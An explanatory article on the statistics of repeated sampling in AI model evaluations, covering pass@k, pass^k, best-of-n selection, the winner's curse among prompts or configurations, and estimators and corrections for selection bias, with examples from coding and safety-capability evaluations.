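# Separating real capability gains from sampling luck in best-of-n and pass@k evaluations

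## What repeated sampling is and why evaluators use it

Repeated sampling means running an AI model several times on the same task and basing a score on all the results. An evaluator might give a model ten tries at breaking into a simulated company network and record whether any try worked. Another might write twenty prompts for the same exam and publish the highest score. Developers and governments use scores like these to judge how dangerous a new model is, and researchers use them to argue that one model or method beats another.

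Such a score depends on both the model's ability and chance, because the best of many random results tends to look good even when the model is mediocre. Separating the two takes a little probability, starting with why the results vary.

### Why a single attempt is a coin flip

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it uses those probabilities to pick one at random. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that, when a model writes code, unlikely tokens come up more often at higher temperatures, and the same prompt sent twice may return two programs that differ in one variable name or in their whole approach. At temperature zero the software always takes the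 most likely token, so in theory the output never changes, but in practice it still does. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, attributes this to causes such as the way providers process requests in batches.

Small differences grow when the model works as an agent, calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next in a loop. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to repair, ten times in each setup. Two attempts at the same fault often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to pursue different solutions. In one setup, the open model Qwen3-32B repaired between 21.4% and 26.4% of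 the faults, though nothing changed between runs. Setting the temperature to zero did not make the results steadier.

An attempt, meaning one independent run of a model on one task, is therefore like the flip of a biased coin. The bias is the success probability, $p$, which nobody knows in advance and differs from task to task. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, gives three example problems that Codex solves in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. One attempt at the 0.17 problem will fail about five times out of six, and an evaluator who sees that failure may conclude that the model can't solve it. Ten attempts would include at least one success about 84% of the time on that problem, but only about 5% of the time on the 0.005 problem.

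### pass@k, pass^k and best-of-n

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. If each attempt at a given task succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Pass@1 is the average success rate. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, again averaged over tasks. For a single task, it is $p^k$.

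Suppose a model solves a task with probability $p = 0.3$ on each independent attempt. Its pass@1 is 30%. All five attempts fail with probability $0.7^5$, or about 17%, so pass@5 is about 83%. All five succeed with probability $0.3^5$, so pass^5 is about 0.2%. An evaluator could therefore accurately report 0.2%, 30% or 83% for the same model on the same task, depending on the metric.

The idea behind pass@k comes from research on software that writes programs, where it is easy to check a program against tests. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) scored its system by "success rate at B", the share of test programs for which the system found a working version within B tries. In 2021, Chen and colleagues built on that work and popularised the name pass@k and an unbiased way to estimate it from a larger pool of attempts.

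*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, a newer metric than pass@k, for simulated customer service, where a shop wants its agent to handle the same request properly every time. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the benchmark's retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents whose users need consistent behaviour.

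Bjarnason and colleagues computed all three figures for agents on SWE-bench Verified. Here are two of those agents, built on the open models DeepSWE-preview and Devstral 2, next to the toy task:

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task with p = 0.3 | 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview, 500 tasks | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral 2, 500 tasks | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

DeepSWE-preview's actual pass@5 and pass^5 are much closer together than they would be if every task had a success probability of 0.344, which would give about 88% and 0.5%. The gap is smaller because success rates vary widely between tasks. The agent repairs some faults nearly every time and others almost never, so extra attempts mostly change the outcome for the tasks in between.

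These formulas apply to whole attempts that don't affect one another. Jiang and colleagues describe evaluation code that broke this rule by counting each unit test (a small automatic check on a program) as a separate attempt. A single program that passed 4 of its 10 tests then got a pass@5 of 0.976, although the model had made one attempt and failed. Agents can alter the systems they work on, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds the condition that earlier attempts must leave those systems unchanged for later ones.

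Best-of-n takes $n$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The candidates may be answers, models or configurations (a model together with its prompt, tools, agent software and settings). Suppose the candidates are five answers to the task with $p = 0.3$. If the score always ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, best-of-5 succeeds 83% of the time, the same as pass@5. If the score is unrelated to correctness, best-of-5 succeeds 30% of the time, no better than a single answer. If the score tends to rank wrong answers above correct ones, the success rate falls below 30%.

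### Why safety evaluators look for a model's best performance

Some developers have said they will require stronger safeguards for models that reach certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. An evaluator who wants to show that a model falls below such a threshold has to worry most about underestimating the model's abilities. If the evaluator wrongly reports that the model can't do something dangerous, the developer might release it without the extra safeguards, and a user with a better prompt and more patience might then find that it can.

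Evaluators try to avoid this through elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, treats elicitation as central to its work. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques that include prompts that encourage strategic thinking, access to a command line or the internet, and software that takes the model through rounds of revision. It also lists generating several candidate answers and choosing the best one. According to AISI, research has found that elicitation can improve performance about as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold.

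Evaluators can use more computing power on a task by allowing a model more attempts or a longer single attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect of raising the limit on tokens per task. On a suite of narrow cybersecurity tasks, models solved around 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. AISI regards a score that is still rising when testing stops as a lower bound. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI says extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work.

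Evaluators can also take elicitation too far. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that they may misjudge a model by eliciting too little or by overfitting, which means tuning a configuration so closely to the test tasks that its score no longer predicts performance on other tasks.

Uplift is the gain over a stated baseline, such as an older model, a plainer configuration, or people working without AI. It is easy to inflate by accident because the two sides may not have had the same number of attempts. Suppose an older model and a newer one each have a probability of $p = 0.3$ of solving a task on any attempt. An evaluator who gives the older model one attempt and the newer one five should expect success rates of 30% and 83%, an apparent uplift of 53 percentage points even though the models are equally able.

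### Three operations called "best of"

Evaluators use "best of" loosely, for three operations that have little in common beyond a maximum.

To measure pass@k, an evaluator gives a model $k$ attempts at a task and counts the task as solved if any attempt passes a reliable check. NIST, the US standards institute, interpreted its results this way when it tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average but reached the end in one of its ten attempts, and NIST took that success as a sign that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own.

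Best-of-n over answers is different because a chooser, such as a person, a second language model acting as judge, or a reward model (a model trained to score answers), must pick one answer without knowing which is correct. Chen and colleagues measured how much the result depends on the chooser. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of their 164 programming problems with one attempt each. When they generated 100 programs per problem and kept the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. When they used the benchmark's own unit tests to choose among the 100, it solved 77.5%. The model had therefore written a correct program for about three quarters of the problems, but choosing by average probability achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Choosing by the total probability of the text instead could do slightly worse than choosing at random.

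Evaluators also choose among configurations or models by running $J$ of them on the same tasks and reporting the highest overall score. They make this choice once for the whole benchmark. An evaluator who instead counts a task as solved if any configuration solves it is doing any-of-k scoring, with $J$ configurations in place of $k$ attempts.

### Could the user make the same selection?

The resulting gain is real only if the person using the model could make the same selection. An attacker, for example, can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, so one who can make ten attempts at a network like The Last Ones gets the benefit of all ten. Repeated attempts may help less on real networks than on simulated ones, since a failed intrusion can set off an alarm and spoil the next attempt.

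In programming, whether users can benefit from repeated sampling depends on whether they have the tests. Kulal and colleagues gave their system a set of public tests to search with, then required its final program to pass hidden tests as well. With a budget of 100 compilations, searching raised the success rate from 25.6% to 44.7%, and anyone with the same public tests could have had that gain. The 77.5% for Codex, however, relies on a selector that Chen and colleagues describe as "an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests". They point out that a programmer using autocomplete has no such tests and wants to see a single suggestion, so 44.5% is the better guide for that programmer.

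Dangerous advice may be even harder to check. If a model writes fifty laboratory protocols and one of them would work, an evaluator with an expert's answer key can find it quickly, while a novice might have to test them in the lab. This is one reason to ask who the attacker is before deciding how many attempts to count. AISI notes that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, their expertise in assessing a model's outputs, and their access to computing power.

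When an evaluator picks the best of several configurations, the user gets part of the gain. Anyone who copies the winning prompt or agent software benefits only to the extent that it really is better, because the luck that helped it win does not carry over. Suppose an evaluator had presented the ten identical Qwen3-32B runs as ten different configurations. The winner would have scored 26.4%, but a customer who adopted it could expect about 23.9%, the average of the ten. Statisticians call this the winner's curse: a candidate chosen for its high measured score tends to have a lower true one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to tune on one set of tasks and report results on held-out tasks, which played no part in the tuning, and calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. How much the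 mistake inflates a score depends on how many configurations were compared and how noisy each measurement was.

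## How much the best of many scores exceeds a typical score

An evaluator can estimate how much luck will raise the top score among several configurations before testing any of them. Suppose the configurations are $J$ prompts for one model. Each prompt has a true score, the accuracy it would reach on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. Its measured score is the true score plus an error, which comes from the particular tasks in the benchmark and the randomness in the model's answers. The error averages zero for a prompt picked in advance, but it is positive on average for the winner, because a prompt with a lucky error is more likely to win.

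### Ten equally good prompts

Take the case where all $J$ prompts have the same true score. The standard error is the typical size of the error in one measured score. For a prompt with true accuracy $a$ and one attempt at each of $T$ tasks, it is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/T}$, so an accuracy of 50% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 5 percentage points. With that many tasks, the errors closely follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. If they are also independent of one another, the expected top score is

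$$a + \kappa_J \times \text{standard error}.$$

Here $\kappa_J$ (kappa) is the average value of the largest of $J$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest draw is an example of an order statistic, the value at a given rank in a sorted sample. No exact formula gives $\kappa_J$ for every $J$, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists values from numerical integration. It also tests the common approximation $\sqrt{2 \ln J}$, which is much too high for small $J$:

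| Prompts (J) | κ_J | √(2 ln J) | Expected top score (true accuracy 50%, 100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 52.8% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 55.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 57.7% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 59.3% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 62.5% |

An evaluator who tries ten equally good prompts should expect a best score of about 57.7%, but anyone who then uses that prompt should expect 50%. Most of this inflation comes from the first few prompts, and trying ninety more adds only another 4.8 points. Since the bell curve is symmetrical, the worst of the ten will average 42.3%, so the best and worst scores will differ by about 15 points on average even though the prompts are equally good.

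Adding tasks reduces the excess, but slowly. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) prove in *SOTA or Luck?* that the excess among tied models is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. By the benchmark-sizing rule they derive from this, keeping the excess for these ten prompts below 1 point would take about 5,900 tasks.

The ten identical runs of Qwen3-32B on SWE-bench Verified offer a rough check of the formula. They averaged 23.9% on 500 tasks, which implies a standard error of 1.9 points and a best run about 2.9 points above the average. The best run was actually 2.5 points above it. Ten runs are too few to read much into the difference, but the fact that they all used the same tasks is a reason to expect a smaller excess than the formula gives.

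### Correlated errors and the effective number of candidates

When every prompt faces the same tasks, the errors overlap. A benchmark that happens to contain many easy tasks raises all the scores together, which doesn't help any one prompt to win. Suppose the errors of each pair of prompts have correlation $\rho$, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Each error then splits into a shared part and a private part:

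$$\text{error}_j = \text{standard error} \times \left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_j\right).$$

$Z$ is one standard normal draw shared by all the prompts, and $\varepsilon_j$ is a separate draw for prompt $j$. The prompt with the largest $\varepsilon_j$ scores highest. The shared part averages zero whichever prompt that is, so the expected excess is $\kappa_J\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times the standard error. A correlation of $\rho = 0.75$ halves the excess, so the expected top score of the ten prompts is about 53.8%.

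For equally good prompts, the correlation depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If all the prompts have the same success probability $p$ on any given task, $\rho$ equals the variance of $p$ across tasks (its average squared distance from the mean) divided by $a(1-a)$. On a benchmark where $p$ is 0.9 for half the tasks and 0.1 for the rest, $\rho$ is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64, and the excess for ten prompts falls from 7.7 to 4.6 points. If $p$ is 0.5 on every task, $\rho$ is zero even though the prompts share all their tasks.

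The formula above needs the correlation of the score used for ranking, and it is easy to measure a different one by mistake. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, compared five fine-tuned (further trained) versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319. When they pooled all the questions, the versions' results had a correlation of about 0.90. But the ranking used the plain average of the two benchmark scores, and GSM8K contributed about 91% of the random variation in that average. The versions agreed much less on GSM8K, so the correlation of the average score was only 0.46. With a $\rho$ of 0.90, the formula gives 32% of the excess expected from independent scores, and with a $\rho$ of 0.46 it gives 73%. The 0.46 also depends on treating individual questions as the random element.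 When Yang and Chen redrew whole MMLU subjects instead, the correlation of the average score rose to 0.92.

The effective number of candidates is the number of independent candidates that would give the same selection bias as the actual, correlated ones. For ten prompts with $\rho = 0.75$, it is the $J$ at which $\kappa_J$ equals half of 1.54, or 0.77. This value lies between $\kappa_2 = 0.56$ and $\kappa_3 = 0.85$, so the ten prompts inflate the top score about as much as two or three independent ones would.

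Yang and Chen calculate a related effective number for a developer who privately tests 27 variants of a model and submits the best to a leaderboard. They calculate how far the best variant must beat a rival before a 5% significance test would count the lead as evidence that any of the variants is truly better. Depending on how correlated the variants are, the required lead is the same as for 5 to 19 independent ones. This effective number matches the test's cut-off rather than the average excess, so it can differ from one that matches the average excess. An outsider can't calculate either without knowing how alike the hidden variants are.

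Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, tested the normal formula on real scores from eight configurations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which differed in temperature, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. They treated accuracy on a large pool of questions as the truth, then repeatedly drew small tests from the pool. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the top score exceeded the best configuration's true score by 3.09 points on average, and a normal model with matching correlations predicted 3.05. When each configuration answered 8 separate questions, the excess was 18.87 points and the prediction was 19.02. Both designs use 64 questions in total, but each configuration answers all 64 in the first and only 8 in the second, so sample size explains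 much of the difference in excess. The normal model was less accurate on ARC-Challenge, where scores were already close to the maximum. With 8 separate questions per configuration, it predicted an excess of 13.1 points, but the actual excess was 8.2.

Viakhirev and colleagues also prove upper limits on the average excess when the errors aren't normal. For ten prompts with independent errors and standard errors of 5 points, the average excess is at most 10.6 points, compared with 7.7 for normal errors. If the evaluator knows only that no two errors are negatively correlated, the limit rises to 14.2 points, because uncorrelated errors can still depend on one another in ways that raise the average maximum.

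### When some candidates really are better

Prompts usually differ in quality, in which case part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the true scores have standard deviation $s$, the errors are independent with standard error $e$, and both follow normal distributions. The measured scores then have variance $s^2 + e^2$, so the winner's expected lead over the average prompt is $\kappa_J\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$.

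The straight line that best predicts true scores from measured ones has slope

$$h = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2},$$

the ratio of true variance to total variance. A prompt that measures 10 points above average is therefore, on average, $10h$ points better than average. An evaluator who knows a prompt's measured score learns nothing more about its true score from its rank, so the same fraction applies to the winner. Its lead splits into

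$$\underbrace{\kappa_J\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}}_{\text{real}} \;+\; \underbrace{\kappa_J\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}}_{\text{luck}}.$$

For ten prompts and a standard error of 5 points, this gives:

| Spread of true scores (s) | Winner's measured lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 7.7 | 0 | 7.7 |
| 2 points | 8.3 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| 5 points | 10.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 points | 17.2 | 13.8 | 3.4 |

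The measured lead alone is a poor guide to the real lead. It is nearly the same in the top two rows, and even when it is 10.9 points, only half of it is real.

Trying more prompts raises the real gain and the luck in the same proportion. With $s = 5$, going from 10 prompts to 100 raises each from 5.4 to 8.9 points. Using more tasks increases the real gain relative to the luck. With 400 tasks instead of 100, the top scorer among 10 prompts is really 6.9 points better than average, and luck adds only 1.7 to its score. An evaluator can estimate $s^2$ by subtracting $e^2$ from the variance of the measured scores, although the estimate is rough with only a handful of prompts. If the errors are correlated across prompts, only the part unique to each prompt counts, and $(1-\rho)e^2$ replaces $e^2$ throughout.

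Animal breeders have long used this split to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage will show up in its offspring. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested it on Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round they picked the best rewrite on a small set of tasks and measured its lead over the others on held-out tasks. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 tasks, the predicted real share of the lead differed from the actual share by 0.064 on average. With 16 tasks, the real share ranged from 1% to 51%. The formula overestimated the real share where a few rewrites scored very badly, probably because a very bad rewrite increases $s$ without making the best one any better.

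Selection can also bias a score even when there is only one candidate. Suppose a new prompt is truly 5 points worse than the current one, the standard error of the measured difference is 5 points, and the evaluator reports the new prompt only if it appears to be better. It will appear better about 16% of the time, and by Hu and Tang's calculation, the reported gain will then exceed the true difference by about 7.6 points on average.

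The best score exceeds the chosen option's true value by less, on average, when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced and whose measurements each have a standard error of 1. The average excess is 0.85 when the true values are equal, 0.54 when neighbouring values are 1 apart, 0.21 when they are 2 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. Because of a simulation error, their 2006 paper, which named the optimizer's curse, reported only 0.22 for a gap of 1 and so made the excess seem to shrink faster than it does.

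So far "the truth" has meant the winner's own true score, but the best candidate may not have won. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the winner's true score from that of the best candidate. In the example with $s = 5$, the winner of ten prompts measures 10.9 points above average and is truly 5.4 points above it, while the best of the ten is truly 7.7 points above it. The measured score overstates the winner by 5.4 points but the best prompt by only 3.2. The 2.3-point difference between the two true scores is the regret, the performance lost by picking the wrong prompt. Someone about to use the winning prompt needs its true score. A safety evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could do with the best of those prompts needs the true score of the best one, at least if the attacker could find out which it is.

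### Extreme value theory and its limits

Extreme value theory describes how the largest values in a sample grow with the sample's size, for normal and other distributions. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the maximum of $J$ independent draws from one distribution, shifted and rescaled as $J$ grows. If the distribution of the rescaled maximum converges to a limit that isn't a single point, that limit belongs to one of three families.

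Which family applies depends on the original distribution's upper tail, meaning how its largest values thin out. The Gumbel family covers tails that thin out about exponentially or faster, including those of the normal distribution, whose maximum grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\ln J}$, and the exponential distribution, whose maximum grows like $\ln J$. The Fréchet family covers much heavier tails. If the chance of exceeding $x$ falls in proportion to $1/x^2$, a hundred times as many draws give a maximum about ten times as large. The Weibull family covers many distributions with an upper limit. For example, the largest of $J$ numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1 averages $J/(J+1)$, which approaches 1 as $J$ grows.

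Extreme value theory has limited use for benchmark scores because accuracy on a fixed set of $T$ tasks can take only $T+1$ values. Given enough prompts with independent errors, one will eventually get every task right by luck. The maximum then stays at 100% and has no limiting shape, even though the upper bound on accuracy might suggest the Weibull family.

Evaluators also compare only dozens of candidates, and the limiting approximation can be inaccurate for so few. Even when the errors are exactly normal, $\sqrt{2\ln J}$ is 39% too high at $J = 10$ and still 21% too high at $J = 100$. For a typical comparison of prompts, the exact $\kappa_J$ is simpler and more accurate. The limiting families matter more to researchers who extrapolate to huge numbers of attempts, such as those who forecast rare failures from a Gumbel tail.

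### Correcting the winner's score

Shrinkage pulls the winner's score towards the average of the candidates, keeping only the fraction $h$ of its lead over that average. If ten prompts average 50%, the winner scores 61%, and $s$ and $e$ are both 5 points, the corrected score is 55.5%. Smith and Winkler (2006) proposed the general, Bayesian form of this correction as a remedy for the optimizer's curse. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before any measurement, updates it with each measured value, and ranks the options by the updated estimates. This lowers the winner's score without changing the ranking if the options share a prior and all the measurements are equally precise. If precision varies, the winner can change, because noisier scores shrink more.

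The corrected winner is unbiased on average if the prior is right, but the correction can fail badly if the prior is wrong. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, show this with estimates, by American neighbourhood, of how well children from poor families do as adults. They simulated choosing the best neighbourhoods in each of 50 areas and corrected the estimates with a normal prior fitted to the data. The resulting intervals contained the true value in as few as 1% of simulations in some areas and in over 80% in others, and they did worse on average where the normal prior fitted badly. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) loosens the assumption about the prior by letting the amount of shrinkage differ between experiments.

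Andrews and colleagues develop conditional inference, which needs no prior. Because the winner must have scored higher than the runner-up, the method treats the winning score as a draw from a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. It then estimates the winner's true score as the value that would put the observed score at the median of this truncated distribution. This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whatever the true scores of the other candidates. The method assumes normal errors with known standard errors, but Andrews and colleagues show that it also works approximately in large samples with estimated standard errors.

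The corrected estimate is unstable when the top two scores are close. Suppose the winner scores 60%, the errors are independent and the standard error is 5 points. The corrected estimate is 59.8% if the runner-up scores 50%, 58.4% if it scores 55% and 43.5% if it scores 59%. A candidate that usually scores well below the runner-up's score would usually win only narrowly, so a narrow win fits a low true score but gives little evidence of how low it is. Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid method that limits how far the estimate can move from the measured score. In the neighbourhood data, the average interval was 1.13 percentile points wide when selection was ignored, 3.58 with the hybrid method and 21.46 with the fully conditional method.

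These corrections can also show that luck is not the explanation. JOBSTART, a job-training trial at 13 American sites in the 1980s, raised earnings substantially only in San Jose, where participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group over two years. When the Department of Labor tried the San Jose model at 12 other sites, participants earned $1,135 less than the control group. In simulations based on the original trial, the winning site's estimate was too high more than four times in five. But San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that the conditional and hybrid corrections moved its estimate by $3 at most. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse can't account for the failure to replicate, and that the programme's effects differed between the sites.

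Sample splitting makes the weakest assumptions. The evaluator picks the winner on one part of the tasks and scores it on the rest, and the second score has no selection bias as long as the held-out tasks come from the same population. The drawbacks are a worse choice and a noisier final score. In the example with ten prompts, 100 tasks and $s = 5$, choosing on 50 tasks instead of 100 lowers the winner's real advantage from 5.4 to 4.4 points, and its score on the other 50 has a standard error of about 7 points. In Andrews and colleagues' simulations of JOBSTART, selecting on half the data reduced the chosen site's true effect by more than a quarter. An evaluator who can get fresh tasks avoids these drawbacks.

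No single correction is best in every case. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two options and found that the uncorrected score had the least bias when the options differed greatly. When the options were similar, cross-fitting, which repeats sample splitting with the roles of the parts swapped, gave the best estimate of the winner's true value. Using all the data without correction worked best for picking the better option. An evaluator can therefore use every available task to choose a prompt, provided that the published score is estimated separately.

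### Reporting the best score for a given budget

A reader can't judge a top score without knowing how many candidates were tried, because 60% is much less impressive as the best of a hundred prompts than as the best of two. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, study a reporting method that Dodge and others proposed in 2019. The researcher publishes a curve of the expected best score against the number of configurations tried, instead of a single maximum. A reader who can try only five configurations can then look up the expected best score for five.

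To draw the curve, a researcher who has scored $J$ configurations must estimate the expected best score from a smaller number $k$. One way is to average the highest scores from all sets of $k$ different configurations. The 2019 method instead draws $k$ scores at random, allowing repeats. With scores of 50, 55 and 60 and $k = 2$, the three sets without repeats have maxima of 55, 60 and 60, which average 58.3. Allowing repeats gives nine ordered pairs, whose maxima average 57.2.

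Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, prove that the method with repeats is too low on average, while the method without them is unbiased. They also warn against the bootstrap, which builds an interval by resampling the observed scores. In their simulations with 50 configurations, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true expected maximum only about 70% of the time by $k = 20$. The sample rarely contains the highest scores the configurations could produce, so resampling usually misses them.

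Dodge and colleagues replied that bias is only part of the error. In their simulations, the unbiased estimate varied the most from sample to sample, and the 2019 method was closest to the true value overall. When they compared two text classifiers using 15 to 30 configurations of each, the unbiased method picked the worse one more often, so they recommend the 2019 method. However, their comparison set $k$ equal to $J$, where the unbiased estimate is the highest observed score and therefore least stable. Averaging estimates over hundreds of tasks favours the unbiased method, because random errors largely cancel but a bias in the same direction on every task remains.

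Whichever method a researcher uses, the curve shows the best *measured* score. It estimates the score someone would report after trying $k$ configurations, including the effect of luck, not how well the winning configuration would do on held-out tasks.

Pass@k is the same quantity with yes/no scores. Replace the $J$ configurations with $n$ attempts at one task, and score each attempt 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The best of $k$ attempts is then 1 whenever at least one of them succeeds. If $c$ of the $n$ attempts succeeded, $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of the $\binom{n}{k}$ possible sets of $k$ attempts contain only failures, and the unbiased estimate is

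$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

which is the pass@k estimator that Chen and colleagues popularised. The method with repeats gives $1-(1-c/n)^k$. For 3 successes in 10 attempts and $k = 5$, the two estimates are 92% and 83%. It may seem odd that the unbiased figure is the higher one, since a task with $p = 0.3$ has a true chance of 83%. But 3 out of 10 is only one possible sample from such a task. Other samples contain fewer successes and give much lower estimates, and over all of them it is the unbiased formula that averages 83%.

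## What at least one success in k attempts says about a model

Pass@k is a maximum too, but it isn't subject to the winner's curse. A winning prompt's score includes luck that vanishes when someone scores the prompt again, whereas a program that passes a reliable test keeps working, however lucky the model was to write it. A proper estimate of pass@k is also right on average, but very different models can have the same pass@k. A pass@100 of 87% could come from a model that solves 87% of the tasks every time, or from one that solves every task on about one attempt in fifty.

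### Estimating pass@k without bias

For $T$ tasks with success probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$ and independent attempts,

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

Evaluators don't know the $p_i$, so they make $n$ attempts at each task, count the successes $c$, and average the unbiased estimate $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ over the tasks. For each task, this estimate is the fraction of all sets of $k$ of the $n$ attempts that include a success. Each set has probability $1-(1-p_i)^k$ of including one, so the fraction has that expected value too, even though the sets overlap.

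The method that allows repeats, $1-(1-c/n)^k$, is a tempting shortcut, since it simply puts the observed success rate in place of $p$. Take a single task with $p = 0.3$, where the true pass@2 is 51%. An evaluator who makes four attempts will see one of five outcomes:

| Successes in 4 attempts | Probability | Unbiased estimate of pass@2 | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 41.2% | 50.0% | 43.8% |
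| 2 | 26.5% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 100% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 51.0% | 45.8% |

The shortcut underestimates pass@k on average because $1-(1-p)^k$ is a concave function of $p$, so its curve flattens as $p$ rises. An observed success rate that is too low therefore lowers the estimate more than one that is too high by the same amount raises it. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, point out that the matching shortcut for pass^k, $(c/n)^k$, has the opposite bias and makes a model look more reliable than it is. In the example above, it averages 14% for pass^2, while the true figure is 9%.

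The bias shrinks as $n$ grows, so an evaluator who uses the shortcut can raise a model's score just by sampling more. For a task with $p = 0.01$, the true pass@100 is 63%, but the shortcut gives 47% on average from 100 attempts and 60% from 500. Chen and colleagues warned of this effect and found that the shortcut still falls short of the true value even when $n$ is more than five times $k$. Tironi and colleagues recommend the unbiased estimate whenever $n$ is at least $k$. When $k$ is larger than $n$, no unbiased estimate exists and the evaluator has to extrapolate.

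### How many attempts to make

An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. If $n = k$ there is only one set of $k$ attempts, so each task scores either 0 or 1. Extra attempts let the evaluator average over many sets. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the exact variance for one task:

$$\sum_{r=1}^{k} w_r\left[(1-p)^{2k-r}-(1-p)^{2k}\right],$$

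where $w_r$ is the probability that two sets of $k$, drawn at random from the $n$ attempts, have exactly $r$ attempts in common. When $n$ is much larger than $k$, two sets rarely have much in common and the variance is small.

If the true pass@5 is 50% on each of 100 tasks, the standard error of the benchmark score is 5.0 points with 5 attempts per task, 3.3 with 10 and 2.2 with 20. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does a similar calculation for the value of $p$ that gives the largest error. On HumanEval, the 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex, the 95% margin of error is at most 5.0 points with $n = 2k$ and 3.4 with $n = 4k$. The paper concludes from such figures that $n$ should be at least $2k$ to $4k$.

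Other researchers follow similar rules. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem to report pass@k for $k$ up to 100, and *QuestA* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, also keeps $n$ at $2k$ or more. But drawing more samples per task doesn't make up for having too few tasks. On the 30 problems of AIME, an American mathematics contest, the worst-case margin is still 7.9 points with $n = 4k$.

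Those margins cover only the randomness of attempts on a fixed set of tasks. Generalising to similar tasks adds a second source of error, because another benchmark might have contained easier or harder ones. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks and got an average success rate of 48%. The standard error was 2.5 points when they treated the 400 results as independent, but 7.3 points when they treated the 20 tasks as a sample from a larger population. More attempts at the same tasks could have removed only a small part of the larger error.

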